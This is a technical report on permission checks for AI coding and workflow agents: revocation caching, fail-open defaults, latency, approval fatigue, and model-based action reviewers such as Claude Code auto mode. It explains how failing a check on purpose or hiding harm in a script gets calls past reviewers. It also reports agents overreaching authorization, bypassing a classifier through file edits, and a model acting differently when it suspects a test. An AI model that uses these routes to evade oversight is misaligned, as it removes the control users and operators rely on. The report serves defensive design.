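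Caching decisions for longer reduces trips to the central service but allows more calls through after a permission is withdrawn. The table is based on Authrim's median of 76 ms per trip and the assumption that one cached decision covers every call.

| Cache lifetime | Calls per trip | Average delay per call | Most calls accepted after a withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cache | 1 | 76 ms | Only a call already approved |
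| 10 seconds | 20 | 3.8 ms | About 20 |
| 30 seconds | 60 | 1.3 ms | About 60 |
| 5 minutes | 600 | 0.13 ms | About 600 |
| 1 hour | 7,200 | 0.01 ms | About 7,200 |

The first few seconds of caching account for most of the time saved. Going from 30 seconds to five minutes saves another 1.1 ms per call and lets through up to 540 more calls after a withdrawal. Nobody would notice the 1.1 ms when each step includes a model call lasting a second or more. At one call per minute, however, a 30-second cache would save nothing. A five-minute cache would avoid about four out of five trips to the central service and let through at most about five calls after a withdrawal.

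These delays can add up. If the finance tool caches decisions for five minutes and the policy service updates its rules once a minute, a withdrawn permission may keep working for almost six minutes.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembering the results of earlier checks and said that if someone's authority changes, the system must update those results systematically. Giving the results a short lifetime doesn't meet that condition, because it only limits how long an old answer can remain wrong.

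Pushed revocation comes closer. *Agent Route Origin Authorization (AgentROA)* (Michalak, 2026), a draft proposal that expired in October 2026, describes a central registry that publishes numbered updates listing withdrawn permissions. Once a gateway has processed an update, it must reject those permissions even if they haven't expired. The numbers should also help a gateway detect missed updates. A withdrawn permission then works only until the update arrives, which could take a fraction of a second on a healthy network and much longer on a broken one.

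A link can also make a fresh check every time. AgentCap, by Suresh and Gao, does this for revocations and never relies on a stored finding that a delegation chain was valid. A team could reserve fresh checks for dangerous actions, such as changing a supplier's bank details, and accept a 30-second cache when an agent only reads invoices.

### When the service is down

A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A link that handles two calls per second receives about 5,200 calls in that time, and it must either refuse them or let them through unchecked.

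Uchibeke's system refuses calls by default. This keeps the permissions intact, but if all four links in the invoice pipeline depend on the same service, a failure there stops the whole reconciliation. Operators can choose to allow calls instead, for example while moving to the new system, and the audit log records that choice.

By default, Oathpost allows a call that gets no decision and raises an alert. Shaw recommends changing this default wherever a policy has to be enforced, and found a bug that shows why. One of Oathpost's connectors, which checks a coding agent's tool calls, couldn't process whole numbers of about nine quadrillion or more, so it never contacted the policy service about calls that contained one. In sessions set to allow calls without a decision, the connector didn't stop these calls, and only a counter of missing decisions went up. Shaw tested the connector by itself,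 so a real coding agent's own permission settings might still have blocked the calls.

A prompt-injected agent could include such a number on purpose. More generally, if a link allows calls whenever a check fails, an attacker can get a call through by making the check fail. Flooding the policy service with requests might be enough to do this.

A slow service causes the same problem when a link stops waiting after a fixed time. In ZITADEL's test, at least 5% of requests took 1.1 seconds or more, so a link that waited one second would treat at least 5% of its checks as failed, even though the service was running. If the link allowed calls after a timeout, those calls would go through unchecked.

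Some approaches fall between refusing everything and allowing everything. Michalak's proposal lets a gateway continue with stored keys and revocation lists, as long as it marks each decision "degraded" so that others can reject it. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on machine identities, recommends refusing high-risk actions during an outage and allowing some reads of non-sensitive data where the business needs them.

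Tokens issued before the outage also keep working at any link that can verify them without the server. Dalugoda notes that token exchange needs the authorization server, so new exchanges fail. A job with a new ten-minute token can continue through a five-minute outage, while a job with a one-minute token stops within a minute. Shortening token lifetimes to speed up revocation therefore also makes work stop sooner when the server fails.

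## How does the delay add up along a whole pipeline?

The delay that checks add to a job depends on how many of them the job has to wait for, one after another. When each link must finish its check before the next link can start, the times add up:

*D = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ*

Here *n* is the number of checks, *cᵢ* is the time that check *i* takes, and *D* is the total added delay. If the job would take time *T* without checks, the checks lengthen it by the fraction *D / T*.

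A pipeline can also split. Suppose the retrieval agent fetches invoices and payments at the same time, and the assistant needs both before it can match them. If branch *j* needs *wⱼ* seconds of work and *dⱼ* seconds of checks, the assistant waits for the branch with the largest *wⱼ + dⱼ*. When the branches need equal work, the added delay is the largest *dⱼ*. Otherwise, checks on the shorter branch may add no delay. If the invoices need 6 seconds of work and 0.2 seconds of checks, and the payments need 4 seconds of work and 1 second of checks, the assistant waits 6.2 seconds instead of 6.

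*MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that delegate to helpers, counts steps in a similar way. When several helpers work at once, it counts only the steps of the helper that takes the most. But *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that parallel agents must each work out conventions and assumptions that a single agent would learn once, so splitting a job just to hide the delay from the checks could easily backfire.

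### Four links and ten seconds of model time

Assume that the language models in the invoice pipeline take 10 seconds in total, and that only the checks add noticeable time to that. The times per check below are also assumptions. The local and remote figures are consistent with the measurements in the previous two sections. The figure for a model reviewer is one second, near the middle of the range that *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) reports, which is roughly 0.2 to 2.2 seconds. The figure of 20 seconds for a person is a guess.

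| Check at each link | Assumed time per check | Added by 4 checks | Added by 102 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local rule or token | 0.2 ms | 0.8 ms (0.008%) | 20 ms (0.2%) |
| Remote service | 40 ms | 160 ms (1.6%) | 4.1 s (41%) |
| Model reviewer | 1 s | 4 s (40%) | 102 s (1,020%) |
| Person | 20 s | 80 s (800%) | 34 minutes (20,400%) |

The last column is for a retrieval agent that fetches fifty invoices one at a time. Model time stays at 10 seconds, which is realistic only if an ordinary program loops through the invoices. If the model chose each fetch, model time would grow and the percentages would be smaller. Running all fifty fetches in parallel would bring the number of successive checks back to four, provided the policy service could handle fifty checks at once.

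Measurements of whole systems show a similar gap between rules and models. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), the checks in one round of work took about 0.2 ms in total and never more than 0.008% of the round's time. That version kept its records in memory, and a local check can take much longer if it has to save an audit record to disk before continuing. In *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, this took a median of 4.1 ms, so four such links would add about 16 ms.

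*ToolFence* (2026) applies rules to calls that match a blueprint of the task and has a model review the rest. On 200 AgentDojo test cases, it raised the average time from 6.31 to 10.3 seconds. CaMeL, a defense that repeatedly calls a model to write code for a restricted interpreter, took 81.7 seconds on the same cases.

Even one extra model call per task can add several seconds. With *TraceGrant* (2026), the average number of model calls per AgentDojo task rose from 5.75 to 6.75, and the average time rose from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds. Without it, each model call and the work around it took about 4 seconds, so the extra call probably explains only part of the 7.3-second increase. *TraceGrant* also puts security records into the model's prompts, which makes every call longer.

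Combining rules with a model reviewer helps only if the rules settle nearly every check. If the rules settle 95% of checks in 0.2 ms and pass the other 5% to a reviewer that takes one second, the average check takes about 50 ms, and the reviewer accounts for almost all of that time.

### Why rare slow checks matter

Suppose each check has a probability *p* of being slow. The chance that all *n* checks are fast is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of meeting at least one slow check is

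*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If 1% of checks are slow, *P* is 3.9% for a job with 4 checks and 87% for a job with 200.

Coding agents often make that many tool calls. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) collected 28.5 million tool calls by coding agents on GitHub, an average of 45.6 per session. *RECEIPT* (2026) describes a company where sessions averaged about 855 calls, including those by sub-agents.

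However, a developer may leave a session open for days and only waits while the agent is working on a request. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts calls per request as well as per session, using the logs of 43 developers. The last column below assumes that each tool call is checked once and that 1% of checks are slow.

| Unit of work | Tool calls | Chance of at least one slow check |
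|---|---|---|
| Median request | 2 | 2% |
| Busiest 10% of requests | 30 or more | At least 26% |
| Busiest 1% of requests | 113 or more | At least 68% |
| Median session | 25 | 22% |
| Busiest 10% of sessions | 176 or more | At least 83% |

Most requests are short enough to avoid the problem, but the longest ones will usually run into it.

The formula assumes that slow checks occur independently. In practice they often come in bunches, because an overloaded service delays every check it receives. Fewer jobs then have a slow check, but those that do may have dozens. The average number per job is *np* either way, or two for a job with 200 checks.

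Slow checks also make the median a poor basis for estimating the total delay. At ZITADEL's median of 33 ms for token introspection, 200 checks would take 6.6 seconds. But 5% of its requests took at least 1.1 seconds, so on average ten of the 200 checks would be that slow, and together those ten would take at least 11 seconds.

*TraceLab* contains a real example of this pattern. For 253,391 tool calls by OpenAI's Codex coding agent, it compares how long the agent waited with how long the tool reported running. The difference can include approvals, scheduling and starting a command shell, so it doesn't measure permission checks alone. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, but the mean was 1.11 seconds. Since 90% of the calls lost 0.24 seconds or less, the other 10% must account for at least four-fifths of the 77.8 hours lost in total. Zhu and colleagues suspect that waiting for approval explains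 many of the longest delays.

Slow checks can overlap when they run in parallel branches, but the job still waits for the slowest branch. *Latency and Cost of Multi-Agent Intelligent Tutoring at Scale* (Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides, 2026) reports timings for a tutoring system that runs three agents at once and then merges their answers. With ten simultaneous users on Google's standard service, each agent had a median time of about 3 seconds, but the median wait for all three was 4 seconds. If the agents' times are independent, all three finish within their own medians only one time in eight.

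Permission checks behave the same way. If the retrieval agent makes its fifty fetches at once, with two checks each, there is a 63% chance that at least one of those 100 checks will be slow and hold up the reconciliation.

### When every link verifies the whole chain

A link that receives a delegation token usually verifies every signature in it, including those that earlier links have already verified. In AIP, a token that has passed through *k* delegations carries *k* + 1 signatures, counting the root grant. If each receiver in a chain of *n* delegations verifies the whole token, the total number of signature checks is

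*2 + 3 + … + (n + 1) = n(n + 3) / 2*

This gives 20 signature checks for five delegations, 65 for ten and 230 for twenty. In long chains, doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of checks.

The work is so quick that this growth hardly matters for pipelines of realistic length. In Prakash's Python benchmark, the times for one to five delegations add up to about 1.6 ms for five successive links. Even at the slower speed of the live two-agent runs, the total would be about 13 ms. If the benchmark trend continued, twenty delegations would take about 16 ms.

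In a long chain, the token's size would become a problem first. Each delegation adds roughly 350 bytes, and the token usually travels in a web request's header, which is limited to about 8 KB. For ordinary web services, AIP lets a sender replace a token larger than 4 KB, a size it reaches at about eleven delegations, with a reference. The receiver may then need another network trip to fetch the token.

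The squared growth causes long delays if every signature also needs a remote lookup. Suppose each receiver queries a central service to check whether each part of the token has been revoked, one part at a time. Five links would need 20 requests, which would take 800 ms at 40 ms each. If each receiver combined its requests into one, the total would fall to 200 ms.

### When small delays matter

Few people would notice an extra 160 ms after waiting ten seconds for a model, but some pipelines have far less time to spare. Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) note in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* that the most common gap between speakers in human conversation is under 200 ms. Four remote checks could use up most of that gap.

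The three voice agents they tested were already much slower than that, with median waits of 2.4 to 3.1 seconds. A tool call added 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. Another 160 ms would lengthen the median wait by only 5% to 7%, but callers are already waiting too long. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) allows voice agents more time on turns that involve tools when scoring how promptly they reply, but callers may be less patient.

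*Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes a practical way to manage the total delay in medical phone calls. The designers set a target time for the whole reply, then divide it among speech recognition, the language model, tool calls and speech output. In such a design, a permission check has to fit within the time set aside for tool calls.

Small delays also matter for agents that use little model time. *Speeding up agentic workflows with WebSockets in the Responses API* (Yu and Nathan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's earlier flagship models generated about 65 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, while a fast coding model reached about 1,000. At that speed, the time OpenAI's service spent handling each request became a bottleneck. The median step in *TraceLab* produced 214 tokens, which would take 3.3 seconds at 65 tokens per second and 0.21 seconds at 1,000. A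 40 ms check would add about 1% to the slower step and 19% to the faster one. A 0.2 ms local check would add only 0.1% to the faster step.

A pipeline can also make many calls without using a model. Uchibeke considers a 53 ms decision acceptable because tools typically take between 200 ms and several seconds to run, but the check adds more than a quarter to the running time of a 200 ms tool. If a batch makes a million calls one after another, 40 ms checks would add about 11 hours, and 0.2 ms checks would add just over three minutes. Running calls in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of checks the service has to handle.

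### How to measure the added delay

A team can measure the added delay by running the same workload with and without checks, then comparing the median and the slowest 1% of calls. In Prakash's HTTP test, the single-link token raised the median from 0.294 to 0.507 ms and the 99th percentile, which only the slowest 1% of calls exceed, from 0.404 to 0.819 ms. The increase was about twice as large at the 99th percentile as at the median. But each condition had only 100 calls, so the slowest 1% is a single call. A run of 10,000 calls would put 100 in that group.

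Whole jobs are harder to compare because the time the models take varies so much. The half-second spread among Prakash's ten two-agent runs suggests a standard deviation of about 0.17 seconds. A team would need about 40,000 runs with the checks and another 40,000 without them for the 2.35 ms of token operations to equal twice the standard error of the difference. *Persona-Execution Separation* had the same problem, and the overhead it reports is a sum of separately timed parts.

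The delay from fast checks is easier to measure by recording a set of real tool calls and replaying them without the model, once with checks and once without. But a recorded agent can't react to a refusal, so a replay misses the extra model calls that wrong refusals cause. The team also needs some live runs to find those calls. Each one takes seconds, so far fewer live runs should be enough than for measuring fast checks.

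The test should run under the load the pipeline will face in use. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides replayed about 100 real student questions with one to 50 requests in progress at a time. On Google's standard service, the median response took 4.1 seconds with one request in progress and 9.3 seconds with 40. Alternating runs with and without checks prevents a busy period from distorting only one side of the comparison.

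The team should also time each request from the caller's side. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that two voice-agent frameworks reported latencies 9% and 22% shorter than the wait the listener experienced.

Brooker (2021), in *Tail Latency Might Matter More Than You Think*, recommends the mean to anyone who measures only one number. The mean also helps find which link causes a delay, because the mean times of successive checks add up to the mean total, even when slow checks tend to occur together. Medians and 99th percentiles don't add up this way. If each of four independent links exceeds its 99th percentile 1% of the time, all four will do so in one job in 100 million. Adding their 99th percentiles would therefore usually overstate the pipeline's 99th percentile, which the team should measure directly.

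## Why do teams loosen permissions for speed?

Developers who explain why they gave an agent broad permissions mostly mention waiting for a person to click "approve", the work of setting up narrower permissions, and the time lost when the rules refuse something harmless. Removing a check that takes a fraction of a millisecond saves little time. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which run commands on a developer's computer and often stop to ask first.

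### Waiting for a person

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. One interviewee, who sometimes bypasses permissions altogether, said that reviewing requests defeats the point of a faster tool because "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another read each request and found it exhausting. In the survey, 20.6% of those asked about permissions approved requests by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, a decline in attention called approval fatigue. But 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

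OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by Codex. 9,280 of them stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. The table estimates the resulting wait, using the times per check assumed earlier for the four-link pipeline.

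| Who or what checks | Checks | Assumed time per check | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person, for actions outside the sandbox | 720 | 20 s | 4 hours |
| A model, for the same actions | 720 | 1 s | 12 minutes |
| A remote service, for every action | 10,000 | 40 ms | 6.7 minutes |
| A local rule, for every action | 10,000 | 0.2 ms | 2 seconds |

Somebody who approves a permission prompt without reading it may need only two seconds, but has to be present to do it. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. The agent had worked until 5 a.m. An unanswered prompt at 10:30 p.m. would have stopped the work for most of the night.

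SyFI TraceLab, a larger public version of the Codex traces described earlier, reports how much waiting time for each tool isn't explained by the tool's own work. This extra wait averaged 1.58 seconds for the main shell tool, which runs operating system commands, and 0.20 seconds for file edits. The difference may partly reflect approvals, which shell commands are more likely to need, but shell commands also take time to start.

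### How Claude Code users avoid the prompts

Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code, published the largest set of figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). It published them to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts with a model that reviews actions.

Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which alone doesn't prove they were careless, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed, so they were willing to say no when a request seemed worth reading.

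Many users had also changed their settings to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% had either used bypass mode, which turns off the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Because that figure combines a drastic step with a fairly ordinary one, a clearer sign is that 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

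Smaller studies suggest that people loosen permissions to avoid repeated prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agent incidents. In 80 of them, users had approved everything in advance to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

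Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than those who didn't. Heavier use of agents might explain both their awareness and their approving without a close look, but awareness evidently wasn't enough to make them read the prompts.

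### What "allow any Python command" permits

A Claude Code rule written as `Bash(python:*)` allows any shell command that begins with "python", whatever follows. Python is a general programming language, so such a command can delete files, read passwords, send data over the internet or start other programs, including ones the user never directly allowed.

Anthropic considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing every shell command. It reports that 5% allow every command outright and another 43% have a rule like the Python one, but it is unclear which users these percentages cover. About 24% of active users have a rule this broad or broader if the percentages cover only those who wrote a rule, and 48% do if they cover all active users.

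Suppose a developer gives the retrieval agent in the invoice pipeline this rule so that it can add up totals. If the dishonest supplier's invoice then hijacks the agent, the rule will also allow it to run a Python program that searches the computer for a database password. Only limits outside the rule, such as which files the operating system lets the agent read, could still stop the search.

A rule that allows a single script can be almost as broad. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. If the agent can edit the script first, permission to run that one file lets it run any Python code.

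### Narrow permissions take work too

Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that managing permissions had been a tedious cycle. His team maintained lists of approved commands by hand, but the agent's commands failed when it joined several together. At the payroll company Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall while the agent waited for access to each folder. People probably write broad rules because they remove the prompts, the upkeep and the wrong refusals.

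Better tools for writing rules may save less time than expected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent doing everyday tasks such as email and purchases. Some approved each action, some relied on a model's review, and some set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. People who set rules saw 10.9 prompts each, compared with 18.0 for those who approved each action, but their total time, including setup, was not reliably shorter.

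Most people in the rules group put off their decisions. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved many actions that went beyond the task. The group blocked a smaller share of overreach, by 20 percentage points, than the people who approved every action individually.

### A model in place of the person

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model decides most of the questions that the user used to answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the steps:

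1. Reading and searching files needs no review, and neither do commands covered by a user's narrow rules. Auto mode ignores broad rules such as the Python one.
2. Edits inside the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect them later in the project's version history.
3. A classifier, here a language model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, reviews everything else. It first gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking.
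4. If the first answer is to block, the model considers the same action again, this time reasoning step by step.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the tools returned. A hijacked agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and text hidden in an invoice doesn't reach the classifier directly. When one agent delegates to another, the classifier reviews the task at the handover, then reviews the helper's actions before the results come back. It can block the handover, but at the second review it can only add a warning.

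The classifier takes a second look mainly to avoid blocking harmless actions. In Anthropic's tests, the first answer alone blocked 8.5% of them, and the second look reduced this to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of real overreach that the classifier let through, from 6.6% to 17% of 52 cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval resumes. If nobody is available to give it, the program stops.

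OpenAI's Auto-review works similarly. In the sample, it approved 713 of the 720 actions that left the sandbox. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three, so it interrupted people about 200 times less often than under manual approval.

### How much delay and cost the model adds

Anthropic doesn't say how long its classifier takes. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed several other reviewers on 682 tasks where a coding agent could cause harm. They built one of these reviewers, Caper, which runs each command in a sandbox and shows the model what changed before deciding whether to keep the result.

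| Reviewer | Basis for the decision | Median time per review | Slowest 5% took at least | Tasks ending in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | None | 19.7% |
| CARE | Rules, with a model for unclear cases | Under 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | Request and command | 0.31 s | 0.44 s | 16.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Request and command | 0.64 s | 1.33 s | 18.6% |
| TS-Guard | Request, history and command | 3.89 s | 5.98 s | 18.8% |
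| Caper | Conversation, command and observed effects | 3.22 s | 6.39 s | 6.7% |

Slower reviewers were not necessarily better. TS-Guard took nearly four seconds and left almost as much harm as no review. Caper's advantage came from checking what the command did, which took about another half second in the sandbox for each command it allowed. With about ten reviews per task, Caper would add roughly half a minute.

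The reviewer can also cost more than the agent it reviews. Caper's model cost 1.35 cents per task, while the agent, a cheap model, cost 0.53 cents. The estimate for auto mode's classifier was at most 5.5 cents, not counting savings from reusing text the model had already processed. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the classifier's tokens in August.

Wrong refusals add a smaller delay on average. If each one requires an extra model call, and that call takes about four seconds as in *TraceGrant*, a 0.4% rate of wrong refusals adds about 16 ms per harmless action.

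### How well people and the classifier catch dangerous commands

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not what it measured. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

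Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. At least in this setting, a tired person clicking through approvals after the classifier would stop almost no additional commands.

The testers had less to lose than a developer working on a real product, and the commands were clearly dangerous, so the results are weak evidence about subtle cases. The 89% figure also doesn't measure how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked.

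People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. The drop may reflect approval fatigue, or the people who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click through them from the start.

Anthropic also had a model grade real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and the sample included only flagged sessions.

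### Independent tests

The most critical test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without being told exactly which ones. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. Of the actions its classifier reviewed, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. At that rate, wrong refusals would add about 1.3 seconds per legitimate action, 80 times the figure for Anthropic's own traffic.

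Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their harder tasks and don't consider the results contradictory. They and Anthropic agree on the main weakness. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Ambiguous tasks test that judgment. Anthropic has since improved the classifier, so the April figures may no longer apply.

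In October, Wu and colleagues compared auto mode with Caper. Auto mode left 14.8% of tasks harmed, compared with 19.7% without review. When they hid the harm inside a script or program that the user had asked the agent to run, auto mode left 62.7% of tasks harmed. It blocked 3.9% of the harmful commands and 3.9% of otherwise identical safe ones, so it didn't distinguish between them. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. These tests used another company's model as the classifier and a different agent model, so Anthropic's own combination might do better.

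Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a safety company, found that improvements to the classifier reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models themselves account for most of this resistance.

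Software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asks for more independent confirmation. Willison gives the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some model files before running its tests. If the program that fetches them is malicious, nothing in the command would reveal it.

### Does less waiting produce more work?

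Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies on its Team and Enterprise plans "ship" about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). It doesn't say whether "ship" means open or merge, or whether it compared users with their colleagues or with their own earlier work.

The users or their companies had also chosen auto mode. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* covers an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. If auto mode attracted experienced people who already produced more code, some of the 25% would have existed without it.

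A trial that assigned auto mode at random would settle the question. The change of default moved many people to auto mode who hadn't asked for it, so comparing their output before and after the switch would be a rougher test that at least reduces self-selection. The change began with most subscribers on August 14, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that newer versions start in auto mode on every plan.

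### What companies report

Surveys suggest that many companies are giving AI agents more freedom, though most of the surveys' sponsors sell security products. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Zorz (2026) reports that 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Zorz introduces the survey without naming a sponsor, but quotes Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio, a security company. Nandakumara says companies allow this because they struggle to set the right limits for a new agent at the start, and later "no one wants to disrupt the workflow". Companies plan to tighten permissions later but rarely do.

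The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates found a similar gap in a survey sponsored by Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. Of the 202 IT and security leaders surveyed, 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% gave agents least-privilege access and only 34% checked authorization when an agent attempted an action. Cequence blames the pace at which companies are deploying agents, which is different from wanting each task to finish sooner.

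Companies are more cautious in sensitive areas. The security company Darktrace found that only 14% of security professionals let AI take corrective action on its own in their security operations, while 70% required human approval. Even in Zorz's survey, only about three in ten organizations would let an agent change a production system without anyone checking its work.

### Does anyone blame automated checks?

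None of these engineers says they loosened permissions because an automated check was slow. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, calls auto mode "far faster than permission prompts". Before auto mode existed, Zhou had begun building a similar automated reviewer to avoid manual checks.

The clearest complaint about model reviewers concerns usage rather than speed. In *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer on OpenAI's forum asks whether the reviewer counts against paid limits and how to turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that Auto-review "sacrifices speed for security" compared with giving Codex full access. They track the added delay but give no figures for it.

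Auto mode has the clearest case of a check removed partly for speed. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the classifier so that routine coding doesn't have to wait for it. In the test by Ji and colleagues, 36.8% of all actions that changed something went through this exemption. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often edited a file to get the same result, and the classifier never checked the change.

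## What is gained and lost when agents are trusted more?

Trusting an agent more can reduce permission prompts and waiting, and some designers also expect trusted agents to cooperate better and finish more work. Experiments so far give little evidence that trusted agents finish more work, and more evidence that they disclose more information and carry out more of an attacker's instructions.

### Three things called trust

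A team that says it trusts its retrieval agent might mean that the agent is competent and nearly always finds the right invoices, that it has good intentions and tries to do what the user wants, or that it has permission to read every customer's payments. The team may be wrong about the agent's competence or intentions, but the permission lets the agent read the payments either way.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines trust as how strongly the party handing over a task believes that an agent can do it within the stated limits and as intended. This definition covers both the agent's competence and its intentions. The paper distinguishes trust from reputation, which is the public record of an agent's past work. An agent with an excellent reputation may still not be trusted enough for a risky task.

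Competence is easier to test than intentions. Two hundred correctly matched invoices are good evidence of competence, but an agent with a hidden goal could match them just as well. Tests designed to reveal bad intentions are also limited, because the agent may notice that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2, where in 43% of transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, so it is hard to know how far good audit results carry over to ordinary work.

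### Why a good record doesn't stop an injection

Suppose the retrieval agent has handled 1,000 invoices without a mistake, and none of them contained hidden instructions. An agent that obeys every prompt injection would have the same record as one that resists them all, so the record barely helps predict what the retrieval agent will do when the dishonest supplier's invoice arrives.

Careful statistics don't solve this. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a cautious trust score for high-stakes decisions, using the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate. For an agent with *n* successes and no failures, this works out to

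*n / (n + 3.84)*

The score is 0.72 after 10 successes, 0.96 after 100 and 0.996 after 1,000. It covers only one kind of work, so an agent trusted with code starts at a neutral 0.5 in medicine. Short records therefore count for less, and irrelevant ones don't count at all. But the calculation assumes that the next invoice will be like the earlier ones, so it doesn't account for an attacker who deliberately writes a different kind.

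Deliberately attacking the model is more informative. In July 2026, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* reported that attackers on a prompt-injection benchmark succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%. A malicious supplier could make 15 attempts by sending 15 invoices. Dziemian (2026) describes a larger contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and some attempts succeeded against every model.

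An agent's good reputation can help an attack spread. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes how instructions planted in a low-rated agent's data can pass into a highly rated agent's work, where users are less likely to notice their original source.

### The Trust Paradox experiment

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested what happens when one agent is told to trust another. They wrote 19 scenarios set in a company, a deep-sea expedition and a colony on Mars. In each, one agent holds sensitive information and at least one other agent asks for help. In one company scenario, a warehouse full of gold is on fire. The manager knows the door code but has orders to keep it secret, and an employee asks for it to help move the gold.

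The researchers set the level of trust in the manager's prompt, which says "you don't trust him at all" for low trust and "you trust him very much" for high trust. They labeled the three levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, but these numbers don't measure anything. They ran 1,488 exchanges.

Their main measure, the over-exposure rate, starts from the least information the task requires:

*over-exposure rate = exchanges that revealed more than the minimum / all exchanges*

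The strictest minimum is zero, so revealing any sensitive information counts. Rules and a classifier identified such information in the final answers. The table shows the rates for agents run on AgentScope, a toolkit for connecting agents.

| Model | Defense | Low trust | Default trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | None | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
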